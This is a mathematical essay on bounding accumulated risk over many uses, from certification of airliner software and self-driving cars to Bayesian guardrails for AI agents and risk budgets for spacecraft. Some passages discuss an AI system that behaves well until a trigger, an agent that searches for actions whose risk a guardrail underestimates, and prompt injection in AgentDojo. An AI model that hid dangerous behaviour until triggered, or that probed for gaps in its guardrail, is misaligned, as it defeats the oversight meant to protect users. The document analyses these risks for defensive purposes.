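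A single failure undoes the argument because it proves that the software has a fault. This reduces π to zero, and an assessor with no other justified belief must allow that q might be close to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength of the method, since it matches what engineers do when a supposedly faultless product fails. They withdraw it, find the fault and start again with what is in effect a new product. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can keep some confidence after a failure, but only with prior evidence that the software, if it isn't perfect, is probably still very reliable.

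### Starting with a small fleet

For a new airliner, the table looks discouraging. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, estimate that a successful type might make 100 million to a billion flights, but perhaps only a thousand test flights before certification. At that ratio, the tests add almost nothing to π. Rushby and his colleagues suggest that certification at first need only give the regulator confidence in something like the first six months, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. They call this bootstrapping, and argue that it explains how aircraft software certification works in practice, though no regulator describes it in these terms. They proposed to test the idea by asking certifiers, for example,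 how many of 100 systems that had met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of an error those requirements were meant to exclude.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this into a method for rolling out a new system, such as a self-driving car, in stages. The method keeps the risk acceptable at each stage and uses safe operation so far to justify the next expansion.

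The early stages matter because most of the risk then comes from doubt about the system. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner types have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but that the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who knows only that a type is new faces a risk of about one in a thousand, 10,000 times the figure that certification was supposed to show. If every flight carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk, the probability of an accident within the first thousand flights would be 63%. Under these assumptions it is about 10%, nearly all of it from the bad types. If a thousand flights pass safely, the type is almost certainly a good one, and the risk on the next flight falls to about one in 7 million.

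A stated risk should therefore also include the certificate failure probability, δ. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue that assessors should count the possibility that their own assessment is wrong, and give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong it can be. If δ is 10%, reporting only the 10⁻⁷ leaves out almost all of the risk of the first flight.

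Staged deployment reduces the number of harms, but it does little to the probability that at least one ever occurs, unless operators find the fault by other means first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has a fault that causes harm in one use out of a thousand. If a developer releases a million copies and people use each one once on the first day, a faulty system causes about a thousand harms before anyone can react. A developer who starts with a hundred copies, each used once a day, would see the first harm after about ten days and could stop there. In both cases, the chance of at least one harm is close to 10%. Starting small therefore does little to protect against a system like SketchyBot, where a single failure is already the worst outcome.

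### Mileage and prior belief: self-driving cars

The best-known calculation of how much testing self-driving cars would need doesn't use prior beliefs. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 death rate for American drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A realistic fleet would have some fatal accidents, and estimating a rate at the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone.

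In December 2025 the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers. He calculated that a hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years, and carmakers sell far more cars than that. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had instead asked whether a developer could establish safety *before* large numbers of people used the cars. A mass-market fleet can gather the evidence quickly, but only by exposing the public to the risk being measured. Strigini accepted their conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is mileage. He thought it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the safety claims a manufacturer could already make, since nobody would build such a car without taking precautions.

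Zhao and colleagues had done this calculation. Let h be the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and suppose that the developer's goal, g, is a rate a hundred times lower. Before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal. In the worst case consistent with this belief, a car that meets the goal only just does so, and a car that misses it has a death rate just above h, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The assessor's odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(h − g), so the number of miles required is

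n = ln(19/9) / (h − g) ≈ 69 million.

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts out 10% confident, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and n rises to 476 million, well above their figure. Most of the saving therefore comes from the initial belief, and somebody has to justify that belief with evidence other than driving. However much safe driving there is, the method never supports a claim that the car is better than the goal.

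The conservative method requires many more miles when deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock's approach requires about 5 billion miles to support a claim that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, and a car that safe would cause about 43 deaths over that distance. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles with the same 43 deaths, even for the assessor who began with 90% confidence.

Both calculations concern a rate per mile and don't specify how many miles are driven. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. If autonomous vehicles drove all of them with exactly the human fatality rate, about 33,000 people a year would still die.

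### When a safe record counts for little

All these results assume that future uses resemble past ones. Strigini grants that this is "normally wrong" for cars but defends the calculations as a check on the best possible case, since a claim that fails even when nothing changes will also fail in practice.

The tests may also be too similar to one another. Ten thousand trips on the same dry road provide much less evidence than ten thousand independent trials, because whatever made one trip safe probably made the others safe too. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who suspects that test results are connected in this way. They find that the assessor needs a minimum level of confidence before testing begins. Below that level, more failure-free tests eventually *reduce* the confidence the assessor can justify, because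 a long run of successes is also consistent with the tests all being alike. In some of their scenarios, a few failures leave the assessor with more confidence than no failures would.

How operators record failures also matters. A safety monitor in a car can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if the log contains only the total number of failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be conservative.

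A change of surroundings weakens the record further. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that has driven through the winter in one city and will now drive in summer. Weather and traffic data make the assessor 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because it doesn't reduce the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable.

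Zhao and colleagues ask the same question about a new software version. Suppose that the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can approve it without further driving. If the assessor is only 99% confident of this, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its goal but has only the comparison to go on for the new one. A very long safe record for the old version can even make the new one harder to approve, because it suggests that the old version was almost perfect and therefore hard to match.

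Updates can also turn a single doubt about the system into a fresh chance of harm with each version. If SketchyBot's developer releases a new version every month, and each has an independent 5% probability of being the dangerous kind, the risk over 60 months is 95% again. The total depends on how much the versions have in common. If they all inherit the same design, most of the doubt may apply to all of them together, and getting through the early versions without harm is then some evidence that the later ones are safe. AI developers often change their models, so the number of substantially new versions may affect the total more than the number of copies.

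An observer learns nothing from a harm-free record if a dangerous system would behave well until some trigger arrives, such as a date, an unusual instruction or a fleet large enough for misbehaviour to succeed. Krueger had this in mind when he declined to treat the absence of danger as strong evidence that an advanced AI system is safe. Under Bayes' rule, a harm-free period raises the probability of safety only if a dangerous system would have been more likely than a safe one to fail by now. Suppose that SketchyBot is safe with probability 95% and otherwise behaves well until a trigger that hasn't yet occurred. After 60 quiet months, or 60,000, the probability that it is dangerous is still 5%. If the trigger is the size of the fleet, the system would pass every early stage of a staged deployment and fail at the last, when the most copies are in use.

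## A guardrail that limits the probability of harm of each action

A guardrail is a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those that look too dangerous. Any guarantee for it involves two probabilities: that its model of the world is wrong, and that an action it allows will still cause harm. The first is a single doubt of the SketchyBot kind and counts only once, while the second adds up over all the actions the guardrail allows.

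*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that limits the probability of harm of each action. The guardrail uses a list of *theories* about how the world might behave, each of which assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm. Each theory starts with a *prior weight*, its probability before any data, and the guardrail updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation.

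The paper compares the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. In a simple vote, the majority could overrule the one member who correctly foresees harm. The guardrail therefore blocks an action if its probability of harm is above a threshold C under *any* theory that is still plausible.

The guardrail ranks theories by current weight to decide which are plausible. A theory stays on the plausible list if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories on the list, which makes the guardrail more cautious. As long as the true theory is on the list, every action that passes has a true probability of harm of at most C, whatever has happened before, so C is a history-conditional bound. By the main theorem, if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true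 theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list forever.

### Why δ counts only once

Misleading observations can reduce the weight of the true theory. The proof limits how far this weight can ever fall.

Suppose two theories about a coin each have a prior weight of one half. The true theory is that the coin is fair, and the false one is that it lands heads 80% of the time. Let W be 1 divided by the weight of the true theory, so that W starts at 2. If the first toss is heads, the weight of the true theory falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.38, and W rises to 2.6. If it is tails, the weight rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71, and W falls to 1.4. Since the coin is fair, the average of W after the toss is (2.6 + 1.4)/2 = 2, which is its starting value.

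When the data come from the true theory, W also never increases on average at any later toss, however many theories there are. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *supermartingale*. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding.

Now imagine an investor who buys this stock at its starting price W₀ and sells if the price ever reaches W₀/δ. The average value of the investment can't exceed W₀. But the price is never negative, so the average is at least the probability of a sale times W₀/δ. Therefore

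P(sale) × W₀/δ ≤ W₀, which gives P(sale) ≤ δ.

This is Ville's maximal inequality, from 1939. A sale happens exactly when the weight of the true theory falls to δ times its prior weight, so the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. For the coin and a δ of 1%, the weight of the true theory has at least a 99% probability of staying above 0.5%, however many times somebody tosses the coin. In the guardrail, α is below this minimum weight, so the true theory stays on the list.

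Markov's inequality would give the same limit δ for any one step. Adding these limits over T steps would give Tδ, which is useless for a long deployment. The maximal inequality avoids this sum because it applies to the whole path of W at once.

In general, nobody can improve on δ. Bengio and colleagues construct a case where the first observation is certain under a false theory but has probability δ under the true one. If that observation occurs, the weight of the true theory drops to roughly δ times its prior value. Both theories make identical predictions from then on, so no later data can restore that weight. The guardrail may then accept dangerous actions for the rest of the deployment. In the terms used for airliners and cars, δ is the certificate failure probability.

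### Harm within T actions

Bengio and colleagues don't state a limit for a whole sequence of actions, but one follows from their theorem and the union bound. If harm occurs within T accepted actions, then either the true theory has dropped off the list at some point, or harm occurred at an action that the guardrail accepted while the true theory was still on it. So

P(harm within T actions) ≤ P(true theory ever leaves the list) + P(harm at action 1, theory on the list) + … + P(harm at action T, theory on the list) ≤ δ + T·C.

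Each of the T terms is at most C because the true theory, as long as it is on the list, would have blocked any action with a higher probability of harm. If the threshold varies between actions, the bound is the sum of the thresholds instead of T·C.

δ may be the larger part of the total for a short episode, but over a long deployment T·C, the number of actions times the threshold for each, dominates. If the risk budget is 1% for a billion actions and half of it goes to δ, the threshold C can be at most 5 × 10⁻¹². Learning more about the world doesn't loosen this requirement, because even a guardrail that used the true theory would need the same threshold.

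### The exploding bandit

The paper tests the guardrail on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms of a slot machine (a "bandit"). Each arm has a random subset of the same ten features, and the agent can see which ones. Each feature adds either 1 or 0 to an arm's average reward, and the agent has to learn which. Actual rewards differ from the arm's average by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of features that add to the reward, so the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories.

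If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms that give the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, which simulates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and ends early without an explosion if the guardrail blocks all ten arms. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several values of C.

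| Guardrail | Blocks an arm if its probability of explosion is above C according to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | the true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't know | Almost no explosions at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | the average of all theories, by weight | No explosions at small C, frequent ones at larger C, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Plausible list | any theory on the list | With α near 0, few explosions and little reward; with α near 1, frequent explosions |
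| Single theory | the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of explosion | About as cautious as the plausible list with α near 0 |

The cheating guardrail involves no uncertainty about the world, so the many explosions under it come only from the probability of harm accumulating over repeated actions. The paper notes that if every action had a 0.1 probability of harm, the probability of an explosion in 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93.

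The real figure should be lower, because few actions have a risk exactly at the limit. The rules of the game imply an explosion threshold at a reward of about 4.1. An arm with two features that add reward explodes with probability 1.7%, and an arm with three explodes with probability 13%. At C = 0.1, the cheating guardrail accepts the arm with two and blocks the arm with three, so the risk of an explosion over 25 steps is at most about 35%.

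The theorem applies only when α is very small. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it guarantees that the true theory stays on the list with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which falls to zero when α reaches 1/1,024. In a separate test without blocking, the plausible list overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees when α was large. It tended to overestimate the risk of the safer arms, but it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous ones, which had a true explosion probability of 50%.

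### Keeping the total to 1%

Suppose a designer wants the risk of an explosion over all 25 steps to be at most 1%. If the designer allots half of this risk to δ, the threshold is C = 0.005/25 = 0.0002, and α must be below 0.005/1,024, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows this and three other ways to divide the 1%. The last column gives the estimated average number of observations the guardrail needs to drop a false theory whose predicted reward is wrong by 1, once the true theory has most of the weight.

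| δ | Threshold C | α must be below | Observations to drop the false theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.00004 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 |
| 0.5% | 0.0002 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.00036 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 28 |
| 0.01% | 0.000396 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 32 |

Making δ smaller requires little extra evidence, because the evidence needed to rule out a theory grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. But the threshold C can never exceed 0.0004, however the total is divided between δ and C.

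With δ = 0.5%, the guardrail would stop almost every game before it began. The list starts with all 1,024 theories, including the one that every feature adds to the reward. Under that theory, an arm with one feature explodes with probability about 0.001, several times the threshold. The guardrail therefore accepts only arms with no features, and about 99% of games have no such arm. In the remaining 1%, the agent can play an arm with an average reward of zero, but it learns nothing because all the theories make the same prediction about that arm.

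Doubt about the world accounts for only part of this caution. A cheating guardrail with the same threshold would accept only arms with no paying features. About a third of games have such an arm, and the guardrail's average reward is also zero. In this game, an agent can't earn anything while keeping its total risk to 1%. Other tasks may offer actions that are both useful and extremely safe, and the main obstacle to accepting those would be the long list of pessimistic theories.

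Bengio and colleagues call such overcaution an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a related agent, which gives up control when its estimate of the best achievable outcome falls below a set level. This provably happens rarely, so the agent chooses most of its actions itself. But many of those actions can still each have a small chance of harm.

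### One shared learner or many separate ones

Suppose that M copies of a system each take T actions. If they pool their observations and use one set of weights, there is only one true theory to lose and one path of W to follow. The aggregate risk is then at most

δ + M·T·C.

If each copy learns only from its own observations, each has its own chance of losing the true theory. By the union bound, the limit becomes

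M·δ + M·T·C.

The first term may be lower in practice, since copies that see the same data will lose the true theory together. But a designer who doesn't know how the copies' experiences are related has to allow for the full M·δ.

A thousand copies of the bandit player with a total risk limit of 1%, half of it allotted to certificate failure, would each need a δ of 0.0005% if they learned separately. This lowers α by a factor of a thousand, so each copy needs about 14 more observations to drop the false theory in the table. Pooling the data reduces the evidence needed, but C has to fall from 0.0002 to 0.0000002 either way.

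With shared weights, however, all the copies lose the true theory at once. A designer who fears a thousand simultaneous accidents more than a few separate ones may prefer separate learners, even though they raise the chance of at least one certificate failure. A shared theory also has to describe every copy's surroundings, which may be much harder than describing one place.

### What the theorem assumes

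The true theory must be on the original list with a positive prior weight, or the guardrail's weights may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The weights then keep swinging back and forth, and each false theory gets a weight close to 1 infinitely often.

To choose α, the designer also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. This is easy with 1,024 equally likely theories, but a realistic list would be far longer. If the prior weight halves with every bit in a theory's description, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about the length of one sentence, has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. With δ at 0.5%, α would have to be about 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁴, so almost any disaster a short theory could describe would stay on the list for a very long time.

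The theorem also assumes that the guardrail calculates the weights exactly. According to Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, trained estimators can approach the exact values as computing power grows, without needing unlimited data. Some error remains at any finite amount of computing power. If the estimated probability of harm can be too low by up to ε, the limit becomes δ + T·(C + ε), so the error adds up over the steps just as the threshold does. Banerjee and Raju subtract such an error from the allowance for each step, so an error as large as the allowance leaves nothing. In the 25-step example, the estimates would have to be accurate to well within 0.0002. Being this accurate on average might not be enough, because an agent that searches for ways past the guardrail would tend to find the actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates most.

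Operators can watch for signs that a certificate has failed. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for another kind of safety certificate. If the certificate is valid, the probability of any false alarm within a fixed period stays below a chosen limit. But a low rate of alarms doesn't prove that the certificate is valid.

### Harm in the next state and harm later

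In the paper's basic interpretation, harm depends only on the state that immediately follows an action, so the theories only have to predict one step ahead. But an action can lead to a harmless next state and still make an accident unavoidable. A self-driving car that speeds up before a blind bend might pass every check until no safe action is left. The guardrail would then block every action, which ends the bandit game safely but wouldn't stop the car. The limit δ + T·C doesn't include harm that happens after this point.

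The theorem allows broader definitions of harm, because harm can be any event to which the theories assign a probability. If harm means any damage that an action *causes*, however much later, the limit is still δ + T·C and covers delayed damage from all T actions. But the theories then have to predict much further ahead, and someone has to decide which action caused which damage.

Alternatively, harm could mean any damage before the end of the deployment, whatever causes it. If the system then behaves as the theories predict, the check on the first action covers everything that follows, and the aggregate risk is at most δ + C. This bound has no factor of T because C is now the limit for the whole deployment. The theories would have to predict all of the system's later actions, including which ones the guardrail will block.

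### Later guardrails

The follow-up paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the limit for one answer from the limit for a deployment. It proposes training a system to predict consequences without pursuing goals of its own. A guardrail uses the system's predictions to withhold any answer that would raise the *log-odds* of harm by more than a threshold, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. An increase of 0.01 in the log-odds raises the odds by about 1%, but if a thousand answers each added 0.01, and the increases simply summed, the odds of harm would be about 22,000 times higher.

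The paper warns that many acceptable answers could combine in this way, so anyone who deploys the system must show how the increases add up. It leaves both the division of a total budget among answers and the case of several interacting predictors to future work.

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Like δ, this probability counts once per trained predictor, no matter how many copies of it run or how many answers they give. But the limit is a product of two quantities that nobody can calculate directly. The paper gives the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot and would have to make 10,000 dangerous misjudgments before severe harm resulted. If 1% of possible predictors would make any given misjudgment, and the misjudgments were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The theorem doesn't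 assume independence, however. If one blind spot caused all 10,000 misjudgments, the share of predictors that would make them all could be as high as 1%.

Other designers have set their limits by measuring how often agents cause harm. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate mobile phones, limits the expected harm per step. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) object in *G-CARB* that a low rate per step can hide a high risk per episode. If each episode had 20 steps and exactly one of them was harmful, the rate per step would be only 5%, but every episode would contain harm.

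The tests used two language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while hidden instructions try to redirect them. A guardrail tuned to the rate of harm per step kept that rate below its limit. But in three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in as many episodes as with no guardrail (13.3% in two settings and 22.5% in the third). Guardrails tuned to harm per episode kept the average below the limit, though at strict limits they stopped almost every episode. A limit per step, C, can still protect a whole episode if the designer divides the episode's limit by the number of steps, T, so that T·C equals the episode's limit.

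These measured guarantees don't require a true theory, but they can't reach very small probabilities. The method of Yu and colleagues can't certify a limit below 1/(n + 1) from n recorded episodes. They used 492 episodes, so their lowest possible limit was about 0.2% per episode. A limit of one in a million would take at least 999,999 episodes. Counting single actions instead of episodes wouldn't solve the problem, because the actions within a run depend on one another. *CASEL* (2026), which also sets its threshold from recorded actions, uses only one record from each run for this reason.

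Runs recorded without a guardrail may also be a poor guide to how the agent will behave with one, because blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). The theorem of Bengio and colleagues allows for this because it holds after any history, including one that the guardrail has shaped.

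## Planning a whole mission within one risk budget

A guardrail with the same threshold for every action allows as much risk on a trivial action as on one the whole task depends on. Operators of vehicles and spacecraft want a risk limit for a whole mission, so engineers who plan the movements of these craft have worked on dividing risk more efficiently. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) describes an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor for up to 20 hours without supervision. Its operator wants to limit the probability of losing it at any time in the mission.

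Control theorists call a limit on the probability of breaking a rule a *chance constraint*. An individual chance constraint covers one rule at one step, such as not touching the seafloor in step 7. A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability of breaking any rule at any step. Individual constraints are easy to plan with because each becomes a safety margin. If the vehicle's position error follows a normal distribution, a 1% limit at one step means the planned path must stay 2.33 standard deviations away from the obstacle. A limit of one in a billion requires a margin of 6 standard deviations, if the normal distribution still holds for errors that rare.

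A joint constraint is much harder to calculate exactly because it involves all the steps at once. Planners therefore use the union bound to replace it with individual limits that add up to the mission's risk budget.

### Moving risk to where it is useful

Ono and Williams compare dividing the risk budget to driving a racing car around a track with a fixed limit on the probability of hitting a wall. A good driver goes close to the wall at the corners, where this saves time, and stays well away from it on the straights.

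Suppose an underwater vehicle passes over a seamount in three steps. It should stay as close to the seafloor as possible, with a total collision risk of at most 3%. The summit, at step 2, is 20 metres higher than the seafloor at steps 1 and 3. The vehicle can change its height by at most 10 metres per step, and its true height at each step differs from the plan by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 metres.

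With equal limits of 1%, the vehicle needs a clearance of at least 23.3 metres at every step. It passes over the summit at this minimum. But it can't dive fast enough to stay that close to the seafloor before and after, so its clearance at those two steps is 33.3 metres and the risk at each is only 0.04%. The plan's total risk is about 1.1%, out of the 3% allowed.

*Iterative risk allocation*, the method of Ono and Williams, moves the unused risk in repeated rounds:

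1. Find the best path under the current limits.
2. Wherever the path stays outside the safety margin, lower the limit part of the way toward the actual risk.
3. Divide the risk this frees among the steps where the path touches the margin, then plan again.

The table applies this to the seamount. In the second stage, each limit moves 70% of the way, as in the researchers' underwater test.

| Plan | Limits for steps 1, 2 and 3 | Sum of the actual risks | Clearance over the summit |
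|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.09% | 23.3 m |
| After one round | 0.33%, 2.34%, 0.33% | 2.62% | 19.9 m |
| After two rounds | 0.20%, 2.61%, 0.20% | 2.93% | 19.4 m |
| Final | 0.17%, 2.66%, 0.17% | 3.00% | 19.3 m |

The final path is 4 metres lower at every step, within the same budget. Moving the limits gradually matters because if the limits for steps 1 and 3 had dropped to 0.04% at once, the vehicle could not have flown any lower at those steps. The procedure would then have stopped with an average clearance of 28.5 metres instead of 26.

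Ono and Williams tested the method on real seafloor data from Monterey Bay, with a 5% risk limit for a 20-step plan covering 100 seconds. They compared it with an older method that uses very large safety margins and with a method that plans from a small number of random simulations.

| Method | Simulated probability of a collision | Average planned altitude | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margins | Below 0.001% | 99.3 m | 1.9 s |
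| Iterative risk allocation | 3.7% | 55.2 m | 4.1 s |
| Random simulations | 8.5% | 51.1 m | 481 s |

The third method produced the lowest path but broke the limit, and planning the path took almost five times as long as the vehicle would need to follow it. Iterative risk allocation left 1.3 percentage points of the budget unused. This is probably because a vehicle that is too deep at one step tends to be too deep at the next, and the union bound counts such a collision twice.

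The method can stop short of the best allocation. In a second test, Ono and Williams's *Iterative Risk Allocation* compared it with a slower method that does converge to the best allocation for this kind of problem. On 237 random problems, the quick method did slightly better on average than the slow one did after 300 rounds. Later work confirms that equal limits can waste much of the risk budget. In the example in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the actual risk was much lower than the allocated risk under equal limits, but close to it at every step after iterative allocation.

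Many controllers plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the union bound in such a controller, which chooses the shares of risk while the system runs. But limiting each plan's risk does not by itself limit the total for the mission. If every new plan is allowed a 5% risk and uses it all on the first step, the risk over 100 steps can reach 99%. To keep the mission within one budget, the controller has to subtract the risk used by earlier steps each time it plans.

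### A Mars landing

Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere of Mars, operators on Earth decided whether to correct each rover's course by checking if the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. During the landing, a spacecraft has to make such decisions alone, because a signal from Earth takes too long to arrive.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, therefore plan a *policy* instead of a single path. A policy gives the best move for every position the vehicle might reach. They replace the joint constraint with a limit on the expected number of steps the vehicle spends in a forbidden state. The probability of at least one failure can't exceed this expected number, so any policy that meets the new limit also meets the original constraint.

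The expected number of failures is also easier to work with because it is a sum over steps, like the mission's objective function. The algorithm adds a penalty to the objective for each step in a forbidden state. With a fixed penalty, ordinary dynamic programming finds the policy that minimizes the total by working backwards from the last step. A higher penalty produces a more cautious policy, so the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the expected number of failures fits the limit.

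The simulated landing has three stages, each of which corrects the predicted landing point and adds a random error. The first stage can move that point by up to 3 kilometres, and the last by only 6 metres. The terrain is a real site on Mars, 2 kilometres square, with slopes and rocks where the spacecraft must not land. The aim is to minimise the distance the rover then has to drive to visit a set number of scientific targets.

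| Limit on the risk | Upper bound on the policy's risk | Expected drive | Price of a failed landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m | 725 m of driving |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m | 911 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter therefore adds less than 8 metres of driving. Between the first and second rows, the best landing point moves to another target with fewer obstacles around it. The algorithm found no policy with a risk near 0.1%, so it left most of that budget unused. To get a 1% risk at this site without setting a limit directly, operators would have to treat losing a Mars rover as being as bad as driving 725 metres. Nobody would say that it is, which is why operators prefer to set the limit.

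These risks are calculated upper bounds. Ono and colleagues measured how cautious their method is on a different problem, in which a vehicle crosses a map with obstacles in 50 steps. They simulated each policy 10,000 times.

| Limit | Failures in simulation | Upper bound on the policy's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 8.05% | 8.70% |

The union bound therefore left little of the risk budget unused on this map. The 0.06% represents only about six failures, which is consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.13%.

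The limit applies to the mission's risk as calculated at the start. If the first stage of a landing goes badly, the remaining risk can be far above 1% without violating the limit, because the landings that go well bring down the average. A limit on the risk given what has happened so far would rule this out.

### Barrier certificates

The union bound needs a probability for every step. A *stochastic barrier certificate* bounds the risk of the whole path directly. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas developed this method in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). The certificate is a function B of the system's state (in what follows, B is this function and not the risk budget). B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises in expectation from one step to the next while the system is safe. Then

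P(the system ever becomes unsafe) ≤ B(start).

This follows from the maximal inequality in the guardrail's proof, since B behaves like the stock that nobody can expect to profit from.

Imagine a robot on a line of squares, ten squares from the edge of a cliff. At each step it moves one square away from the edge with probability 2/3 and one square closer with probability 1/3. Let B be 1/2^x, where x is the distance from the edge in squares. At the edge, B is 1. Elsewhere, its expected value after one step is

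(2/3) × (B/2) + (1/3) × 2B = B,

so B never rises in expectation. The probability that the robot *ever* falls is at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, however long it keeps moving. A limit per step, added up over the steps, would need a separate argument that the danger falls as the robot moves away.

Now put a wall 20 squares from the edge, so that the robot stays where it is whenever it tries to go further. At the wall, B rises in expectation by about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, because the robot can move closer but not further away. If B can rise by at most c per step in expectation, the limit over T steps becomes

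P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ B(start) + cT.

The proof adds to B an allowance that starts at cT and shrinks by c at every step. The total never rises in expectation and is still at least 1 in every unsafe state, so the earlier argument applies. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives a proof of this kind, and *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) uses the bound to check more complex requirements on a system's behaviour over time.

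| Steps | Limit from the certificate | Approximate true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 0.42% | 0.26% |
| 1 million | 32% | 15% |
| 10 million | No information | 80% |

The limit B(start) + cT has a fixed part and a part that grows with time, like the guardrail's limit of δ + T·C. But here both parts are probabilities of harm, and the chance that the model of the system is wrong must be added to them. For a fleet of M such robots, the limit would be M·(B(start) + cT).

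The version with c is older than the term "barrier certificate". In *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Steinhardt and Tedrake credit it to Kushner, who published such bounds in the 1960s but gave no general way to find a suitable function. They argue that most robots need this version because a function that never rises in expectation generally exists only if the random disturbances vanish near the point where the robot comes to rest.

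In one of Steinhardt and Tedrake's examples, a controller balances a pendulum upright while noise disturbs it 100 times a second. Their certificate shows that, from a fairly large range of starting positions, the probability of tipping more than 30 degrees within an hour is below one in a thousand. An estimate from a simplified model puts it near 10⁻¹⁰ for the best starting positions. They consider the certificate good enough in practice, since most users want to know where a robot is 99% safe. The difference matters much more for a long deployment. If the hourly figures are added up over a year, the certificate's limit reaches 100% before the year ends, while the estimated risk for the whole year is about one in a million.

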